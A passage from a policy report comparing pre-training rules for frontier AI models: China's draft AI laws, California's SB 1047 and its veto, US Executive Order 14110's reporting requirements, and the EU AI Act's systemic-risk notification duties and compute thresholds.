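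Version 3.0, from June 2025, keeps the negative list. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe its core as "a risk-calibrated licensing and registry regime based on a negative list model". They add tax incentives and outside evaluation services to support smaller companies, and a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI providers. They also propose whistleblower protection, which could matter a good deal for permits that apply before release, because a laboratory's own staff may be the only people who know it is training something on the list.

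### The Scholars' Draft and "critical AI"

In March 2024, a separate group circulated its own draft, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, usually known as the Scholars' Draft. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law led the work, which involved seven universities, and explains the draft's design in an essay for Yang and colleagues.

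The draft would have the authorities grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could do, much as in Article 23 of the Model Law. It reserves the strictest treatment for "critical AI", which includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach a certain level of capability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have extra duties to organise for safety, assess and disclose risks, and prepare for emergencies. Zhang does not list a permit among these duties.

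These duties could still begin before training. Yang Jianjun, another of the drafters, argues that developers of critical AI should plan, build and start using security measures at the same time as the AI itself. Chinese cybersecurity law already applies this rule to critical infrastructure. Under this rule, the laboratory in Hangzhou would have needed a security plan by the time it had a plan for its model, but it would not have needed permission to proceed. However, the developer has to know at the planning stage that its model will be critical. A company building software for a power grid knows this from the start, but a company training a foundation model may not know whether it has reached the capability level until it can test the result.

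Zhang's group would exempt scientific research and free, open-source AI. Han Xuzhi, a law professor in Shanghai, defends both exemptions in the same collection. He wants a Chinese AI law to cover the whole process from development to use, unlike the EU's, which he sees as applying when AI reaches the market or goes into service. But he would exempt pure research, because university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality rules. His version would cover the development of products that eventually go to third parties or the public, but not research that produces no product or service.

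That test is easy to apply later but hard on the first day of training, when a laboratory may not have decided what to do with its model. It could also exempt a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own research, one of the cases that most worry supporters of early permits. The Model Law handles this case better, at least for anything on its list, because its permit depends on the work rather than on who receives the product.

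Industry-minded experts would probably resist either draft if its special category became large. Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, argues in the collection that China is still catching up in AI and that uniform regulation could slow it further. She would define the high-risk field narrowly, by use, capability and number of users, and simplify filing for small companies.

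### Where China's own AI law stands

Scholars' drafts have had an uneven influence on Chinese legislation. Graham Webster, introducing the DigiChina forum, gives the example of the privacy law that took effect in 2021. A team from the same academy drafted a version in 2005 after a government office asked it to work on the subject. The project then stalled for years, and little of the scholars' text is visible in the final law.

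The State Council, China's cabinet, planned in 2023 to send a draft AI law to the national legislature, and Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported the same intention for 2024. The 2025 plan no longer mentioned a specific AI law and referred only to legislative work for AI's healthy development. Many observers concluded that the government had paused the project, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025).

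The prospect of an AI law revived in May 2026, when the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. Phoebe Zhang reported in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean* that this was the first official confirmation of such a law. The legislature was more cautious in its plan for the year, telling the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting but leaving the timing of any review to circumstances.

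China still had no national AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported another official promise to speed up work on one. Two days later the legislature's standing committee closed a session at which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities and ratified an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures.

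It is unclear whether an eventual bill will require permits for research, but Zhi Zhenfeng, a prominent scholar at the academy's Institute of Law, has other priorities. He told Legal Daily, in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), that China should continue to regulate AI field by field and write a unified law when conditions are ripe. Over the next three to five years, he would free up the supply of data and computing power, clarify who is liable for harm, and move the existing rules on filing and safety assessment into higher-ranking legislation. He also wants lawmakers to put encouraging innovation first and leave companies room to experiment.

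## Safeguards required before training: California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions before training a very large model, but they would not have needed permission to start. A developer would have had to write its own safety plan and publish most of it. Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in the state Senate in February 2024. Both houses passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

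Security against theft only helps if it is in place before the model exists. A developer can also prepare to shut a model down without knowing exactly how capable it will become.

Wiener presented the bill as a way to write into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In a July letter to the legislature, Anthropic (2024), the developer of Claude, noted that 16 companies had committed that May to publish safety frameworks much like the plans in the bill. But in a second letter in August, Anthropic told Newsom that some companies still had no framework and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about the one it had.

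### What was due before training and what could wait

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists what a developer would have had to do before beginning to train a covered model:

- protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers;
- be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly;
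- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and make senior staff responsible for it;
- publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send that copy to the Attorney General, who could ask to see the full version;
- take reasonable care to adopt other appropriate measures against critical harm.

The bill's definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

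The protocol had to set out protections that would amount to reasonable care if they worked. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. It also had to describe how the company would test the model, how the tests would account for later modifications to it, and when the company would shut it down. The company could change the protocol as it learned more, but had to publish any material change within 30 days.

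A second set of duties applied before the developer used or released the model:

- assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm;
- record the tests and their results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards against critical harm in place;
- take reasonable care to make the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, traceable to it.

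If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could neither use nor release the model.

The bill counted internal use of a model as "use". Suppose a company starts a $200 million training run on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 December. It would need its security, shutdown capability and published protocol in place by 1 March. If its engineers wanted the model to write code for another product in September, the company would have to finish the assessment and safeguards by then, because the bill exempted only training or evaluating that same model and complying with the law. Having the model help design its successor would also count as use.

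The company would have to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model. It would also have to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents, such as theft of the model's weights, within 72 hours.

The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters, such as cloud companies, to identify any customer using enough computation to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

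### Covered models, fine-tuned copies and open weights

A developer could tell from its own plans whether a model would pass both thresholds for a covered model, 10^26 FLOP of training computation and a training cost of $100 million, estimated from average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models. In June 2024 the most advanced models used only about a tenth of the computation threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

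Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, also created a new covered model. If a second company did this, it became the new model's developer and needed its own safeguards before it began fine-tuning.

Below that level, the original developer was meant to remain responsible. The Assembly committee doubted that this was workable under the June version of the rule. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). According to a leaked specification, which the committee treated with caution, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore change a model a great deal with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning that would make them responsible for it.

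The bill's final wording counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheaper fine-tuning, which is the most common kind. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, so they seem to have intended a broader definition, and a court might have had to decide which one applied.

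A **full shutdown** meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping all copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. The shutdown duty therefore did not cover copies of openly published weights on other people's computers.

Earlier drafts were less clear about which copies a developer had to be able to shut down. The 16 April 2024 version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", which could be read to include a stranger's laptop. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the shutdown duty would make it harder for developers to publish their weights. A developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded, so requiring this would in practice have banned open release. In June the Assembly committee limited the duty to derivatives under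 the developer's control and made clear that a company could build the shutdown capability into its hardware instead of the model. The final text also limited the duty for the model itself to copies under the developer's control.

As a result, the shutdown duty offered little protection once a developer had published a model's weights. The main protection for open models was the assessment before release, because that was the developer's last chance to prevent a dangerous copy from spreading. A cloud company could still have cut off a downloaded copy running on a very large rented cluster, but not one running on somebody's own machines.

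### Fines based on the cost of training

The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later one. For the $200 million run above, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for any later one. A start-up with no sales could still face a large fine, unlike under the Chinese Model Law.

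These fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that began training without a protocol would not have owed a fine for that alone. But the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply or stop.

The April version did nearly the reverse, allowing fines without any harm but limiting injunctions to cases of harm or imminent danger. Anthropic had asked for enforcement mostly after a catastrophe, and its August letter still called the power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". But without that power, if a company ignored its duties before training, the state could have done little until somebody was hurt or in danger.

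The protocol could also matter in a lawsuit. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. Anthropic liked this part because it gave companies a financial reason to write protocols that worked, while letting the companies decide the details.

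### How the duty before training changed

| | April 2024 | June 2024, as the Assembly committee proposed | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption before training | Available if the developer could exclude hazardous capabilities | None | None |
| Duty not to start a run that posed an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
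| Who would receive the protocol | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions |
| Fines without harm or imminent danger | Yes | Yes | No |

In the April version, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that would make the listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause. A developer could qualify by showing that its planned model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe, and would be no more capable in general.

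The bill required the developer to certify its claim, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. If the developer had made an honest mistake, it had 30 days after training to report the error and had to stop operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

A developer without an exemption needed safeguards much like those in the final bill. It also had to "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that the model, or someone using it, could cause a critical harm. This came closer to a ban on dangerous training runs than anything in the final text, although the developer would have applied it itself.

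The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June because it thought asking developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing. It also thought that a bill treating models above a certain size as inherently risky should not exempt some of them entirely. In the same rewrite, the committee replaced the duty to refrain from training with a milder duty to take other reasonable measures against critical harm. The changes removed an easy way for developers to avoid the bill's requirements, but also the only rule that could have required a company not to start training.

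Until it was amended in August, the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to review the companies' certifications, issue safety guidance and charge fees. Anthropic objected in July that the office would be setting standards in a field with no established best practices, and that its staff would have no experience building frontier models. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, yet they found many ambiguities in it when the company first applied it to a product. A state office might write worse standards, and companies would be legally required to follow them.

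Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the office. According to Tech Policy Press, they also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Under the amendments, companies would publish their protocols instead of filing them with the office, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, would write rules for auditors and non-binding guidance for developers, and a new nine-member board would oversee it.

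Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. In an August letter to the speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### Assessing a model that does not exist

Opponents' main objection to the early duties was that nobody can assess a model before training it. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies said the bill put developers in "a perpetual catch-22", because a developer could not train a model until it had shown the model was safe, and could not show that without training it. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), from another group of opponents, complained that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models "even before training begins".

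This misdescribed the exemption. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, responded that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could rule out hazardous capabilities. The committee expected that most developers could not rule them out, but they could still train their models once the safeguards were in place. By April, making that determination had become optional. The coalition's word "guarantee" was also too strong, since under the June text reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

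But the objection did apply to the duty not to start a training run that posed an unreasonable risk. To comply, a company would have had to judge how dangerous a model might be before building it, and the Attorney General could have sued if that judgment was wrong. The Senate committee listed this duty in its summary of the bill but did not address it in its reply to the Chamber.

The final bill avoided most of this problem by requiring a description of future tests, which a company can write before training, instead of test results. According to the sponsors' summary, the protocol would describe "how the covered model will be tested", and the developer would assess the model itself later, before using or releasing it.

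Anthropic objected more narrowly that training might last several months, so it was impractical to state every detail of the later tests before a run began. The June text required the protocol to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The final text moved that requirement to the records kept before use or release, when the developer would know which tests it had run.

A developer would have had to choose security that was "appropriate in light of the risks" before it could measure those risks, and a surprisingly capable model might have needed much more protection than the company had planned. A sensible protocol would have set conditions in advance. For example, if a test showed that the model could help make a weapon, the company would tighten its security before continuing. Anthropic's policy already worked roughly this way, with stricter measures at higher levels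 of risk. The bill did not expressly require such conditions, except for a full shutdown, so a weak protocol might have met the formal requirements, at least until an auditor or a court examined it.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to cover. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

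Both complaints would still have applied if the legislature had moved every duty from the start of training to the day of release, because the bill would have covered the same models and taken no account of the same circumstances. Newsom did not mention in his message that some of the duties began before training. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

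Newsom's second complaint does affect timing, though. A developer starting to train a general-purpose model does not know whether a hospital, a bank or a video game will use it, so a law based on the setting could not apply until someone chose one. A bill rewritten to satisfy Newsom on this point might well have lost its early duties, even though he did not ask for that.

Newsom's complaint about basic functions was also somewhat unfair, because the bill addressed mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million and set no standard for how well a model wrote emails or summarised documents. But he was right that the developer of a large model would have had to go through the whole procedure even if its customers wanted the model only for such tasks.

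Newsom's two complaints called for opposite changes, since adding small models would widen the law and limiting it to risky settings would narrow it. Wiener made a similar point in his response, saying that the veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which became law and places duties on the company instead of tying them to the start of a training run. A federal bill in 2026 revived the idea of requiring a shutdown capability.

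## Reporting planned training runs: US Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report large training runs but gave the government no part in the decision to start them. The order required less of developers than SB 1047 would have, because they only had to describe their safeguards and could decide what those should be.

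Advance notice gives officials time to prepare for a powerful model that they may otherwise first hear about when the public does. Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, described the reports as a way "to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Notice also doesn't require officials to judge an untested model, which is the main difficulty with permits. But a report does not by itself stop a training run, so officials alarmed by a plan would need some other power to act.

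### What section 4.2 required

An executive order instructs federal agencies, so companies owed nothing until the Commerce Department acted. Section 4.2(a), in the text from the Executive Office of the President, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring information from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to do so. These companies would have to report, on an ongoing basis:

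- any current or planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the models' weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the models safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim rule covered only tests that a company had chosen to run.

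The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well, even if its developer had added safeguards for ordinary users.

Because this definition depends on what the finished model can do, the order set thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching from one to the other. The wording literally covered only a model that "was trained" above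 the threshold, which fits poorly with a duty to report plans, and Commerce later proposed clearer wording.

The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. The interim definition covered machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Knowing where these clusters are gives a government some chance of noticing a large unreported training run.

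Foreign companies could also rent American chips to train a model. Under Section 4.2(c), the Commerce Department had to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs if the resulting models could help with cyberattacks.

### Why this was not an approval requirement

Some officials and journalists made the order sound like an approval system. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar", according to wire reports by Boak (2024) and others. One of those reports, from Reuters, said developers had to share their test results before release.

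Section 4.2(a) sets no safety standard for a model to meet, and it gives nobody the power to refuse, delay or attach conditions to a training run or a release. It also sets no waiting period, so a company could report a planned run one day and start it the next.

Opponents also exaggerated the reporting requirement. The order required a demonstrated intent to develop a system, which is more than considering one, and its thresholds excluded almost every AI system. Yet a member of Congress complained at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that developers had to notify the government "if they are even considering developing new AI systems". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that also criticised the order, more accurately described section 4.2 as gathering information and requiring disclosure.

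Reporting was still compulsory. "Any company that doesn't want to comply is a red flag for me," Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters. Under the rule her department later proposed, a company that failed to file could be ordered to produce the information or be criminally prosecuted, according to Mondaq (2024). The training itself would have remained lawful even if the company had not reported it.

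### The survey of January 2024

Commerce began with a mandatory survey of companies that its Bureau of Industry and Security had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The Bureau, which administers export controls and studies the industries that supply the military, issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Raimondo said the companies would have 30 days to respond. The survey was meant to give the government key information about some of AI companies' most sensitive projects, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a summary of a talk Raimondo gave at Stanford.

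A later letter to the Bureau from SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, hints at what the survey asked. SIIA wanted the questions to focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment and more on whether a company had the right safeguards. It also wanted them to reflect the fact that outside evaluators are seldom in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release. The letter also mentions benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities. If these comments reflect the original questionnaire, the Bureau had asked companies both which training runs they were planning and when they would stop one.

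### The proposed quarterly reports

The survey went only to companies the Bureau had picked. In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required every company above the thresholds to come forward without being asked and to keep reporting.

The rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify the Bureau if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) points out that intent alone would have triggered the requirement. The Bureau intended to cover biological models in a separate survey.

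Companies would have had to email notices by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions, giving the company 30 days to answer, then 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

Under the rule, the Bureau would usually have learned of a training run before it began, but not always. Suppose a company plans in September to start a run on 1 March. It would notify the Bureau on 15 October, because the run falls within the next six months. If the Bureau's questions arrived on 1 November, the answers would be due by 1 December, three months before training. But if the company decided on the run only in late January, its next notice would not be due until 15 April, six weeks after training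 began.

The Bureau's questions had to cover the three subjects listed in section 4.2(a) of the order, and a fourth: other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. The questions could also go beyond these four subjects. In its notice, the Bureau attributes the fourth subject to the order, although section 4.2(a) does not list it.

The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. It did not specify whether a company should add together the operations from several runs on the same model. This could matter for a developer that stayed just below 10^26 operations in pre-training and then did much more training.

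The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. The machines would need faster links, of more than 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters. They would no longer have to be in a single data centre, so a cluster spread over several neighbouring buildings could count. The threshold would stay at 10^20 operations per second, but would not include the higher speeds that chipmakers quote for calculations that skip zeros.

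The Bureau justified the reporting requirements as a study of the defence industry because it was relying on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Critics disputed this use of the Act. The Bureau said the government needed to know how many companies were building these models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether attackers could disable them. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. The answers would help officials decide whether to "stimulate development" of the models or invest in defences against them, so a company that reported a training run might have received government help with it.

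### What commenters objected to

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It noted that the order's minimum threshold was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15.

Industry groups thought this estimate was much too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that each report would need work from staff who run the hardware, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand for computing, and handle legal matters. It asked for annual reports. SIIA and CCIA (2024) would have accepted reports twice a year. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions.

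The companies probably knew better than the Bureau how long the reports would take. But even ten times the Bureau's estimate would come to less than two full-time employees per company, a small cost compared with a frontier training run. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* made the same comparison and supported the quarterly schedule.

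The industry groups had a stronger point about security. A company's answers would reveal its training plans, the location of its hardware and the measures that protected its weights, all useful to a thief. SIIA warned that sending an encrypted file in one email and its password in another would not protect the file if an intruder got into the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like one the government's cybersecurity agency already used. All three groups also wanted clear protection from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records. The Bureau had promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but its proposal did not mention these requests.

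CCIA found the definition of a training run unclear and wanted a list of activities that did not count. CCIA and the Chamber also asked whether a company would have to describe the same cluster again every quarter. The Bureau promised in its introduction to the rule that a company with no changes could send a simple notice, but did not include this in the proposed legal text.

The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), supported collecting the information but objected to using computation to decide who had to report. It preferred thresholds based on performance because, like Newsom, it thought that smaller models could be more dangerous than larger ones. Such thresholds could not apply to a run that a company was still planning. The center also worried about open-source projects, where contributors in several countries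 may not know who "owns" or "possesses" the model. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for limited government, wanted the Bureau to withdraw the rule.

Safety groups asked for more reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) pointed out that important developments could happen within days, between quarterly reports. It recommended that companies report unexpected dangerous capabilities within a week and send the raw data from their red-team tests along with any averages. An average could hide the most important result, for example if a model gave most experts little help with a biological weapon but gave a few a great deal. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also called for extra reports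 on unexpected developments and for a reporting schedule based on the usual length of large training runs.

The Future of Life Institute also criticised the cluster threshold, because a cluster that fast could complete a biological run of 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes. It suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be more suitable, since a cluster of that speed would need roughly a quarter of a year for a run of 10^26. The institute also proposed a national register of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for employees. Both would have helped officials check companies' reports without relying only on the companies' word.

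### What came of the reports

In October 2024 the Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) repeated the announcement. Neither document gave the number of companies, their names or any of the information they reported.

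It is unclear which models the test results covered, because the Bureau had written a month earlier that virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold. Companies may have reported tests on their smaller, existing models. There is also no public account of whether any company refused to answer, or whether the government learned of a particular run before it began.

The government's use of the answers is just as unclear. At a July 2024 hearing, printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), Kendler told senators that the Bureau's "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" informed its export controls and several agencies' national security work. She was speaking of the Bureau's industry surveys in general, so officials could have used the AI answers in these ways, but her remark doesn't show that they did. The Defense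 Production Act forbids publication of the answers unless the President decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. Companies wanted to strengthen this confidentiality, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the reports were worth collecting.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the Bureau may have kept the power to collect them, because it had run its industry surveys under the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order. The Bureau is not known to have used that power to continue the AI reports.

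The Bureau had not finished the quarterly reporting rule when the order ended, and it is not known to have finalized or formally withdrawn the rule since. In September 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, a sign that the administration wanted fewer such duties. The administration's June 2026 order on advanced models sought voluntary access before release and did not restore reporting on planned training.

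## Notifying the European Commission of a systemic-risk model

The European Union has a notification requirement like the one the United States dropped, and notice can be due before training starts. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", 10^25 FLOP of training computation, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notice must contain much less information than the American reports did, mainly an estimate of the computation.

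Other parts of the AI Act exempt research and development on a model before it goes on the market. A company that reads this exemption broadly could conclude that it does not have to notify the Commission until release. The Commission expects notice earlier, and the EU's Court of Justice is not known to have ruled on the question.

### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure these capabilities before the model exists, the article presumes them in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The company can dispute this presumption.

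The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The criteria, in an annex to the Act, include the model's size and number of users. Since nobody can count users before release, designation suits finished models better than planned ones.

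A company whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

If a company fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate its model as posing systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the duties for systemic-risk models then apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so failing to notify does not delay them. The company may also have to pay a fine.

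### When notice falls due

Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, explains why a company may have to give notice before it finishes training a model. Training a general-purpose model takes "considerable planning", including allocating computing resources in advance, so a company can know "before the training is completed" that the model will pass the threshold. Recitals do not create duties by themselves, but courts can use them to interpret the Act's articles.

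The guidelines move the notification date earlier still. Because planning happens before the main pre-training run, the European Commission wants companies to estimate their total computation before that run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the company should track its actual and expected computation for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total passes or will pass the threshold.

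Suppose a company plans to start training a model on 1 March. On 20 January it settles on a plan that it estimates will need 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its notice is due by 3 February, almost four weeks before training. If it had made the estimate on 28 February, it would have had until 14 March, so the notice could have arrived after training began. Under the guidelines, companies should make the estimate before training starts, but the same deadline does not apply to the notice.

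Even a company that waited until its model had passed the threshold would usually have to notify during training. A 100-day run that started on 1 March and used 5 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady pace would pass 10^25 FLOP after 20 days, on about 20 March. Notice would be due within two weeks, by early April, about two months before the run ended.

A smaller project could trigger the duty much later. If the company had planned to use only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it would not have had to notify the Commission in January. If it then decided in August to add 4 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, the expected total would rise to 1.2 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period would start with that decision.

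Companies should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Companies can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model whose abilities they copy into a smaller one.

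The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, partly because companies may have to estimate their compute before training is complete. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore use 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate. It would have to notify the Commission once it realised it had passed the threshold, which is why the Commission tells companies below the threshold to keep tracking their total compute.

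### Arguing that a model is an exception

When a company notifies the European Commission, Article 52(2) lets it argue that its model should not count as a systemic-risk model despite passing the threshold. The obvious argument is that the model will be well behind the most advanced models. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so this argument becomes easier to make as the leading models improve. A company that has not finished training can support the argument with forecast test scores.

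The company has to prove its case, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot rely on its safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model with dangerous capabilities poses systemic risks even if the company has taken precautions. Those precautions count only towards the company's duty to reduce the risks.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the Commission's file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so training could end before the company gets an answer. The duties for systemic-risk models apply while the company waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

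This resembles the exemption in the April 2024 version of California's SB 1047, except that developers there would have certified their own exemption and immediately avoided most of the duties. In the EU, the Commission decides and the company has to comply while it waits, so it gains much less from making a doubtful claim.

### The exclusion for research and development

Several parts of the AI Act suggest that a company owes nothing while it is still training a model:

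- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it is on the market.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before that point out of the definition of a general-purpose model.
- Article 3(3) defines the "provider", who owes the notice, as someone who develops a model and also places it on the market.
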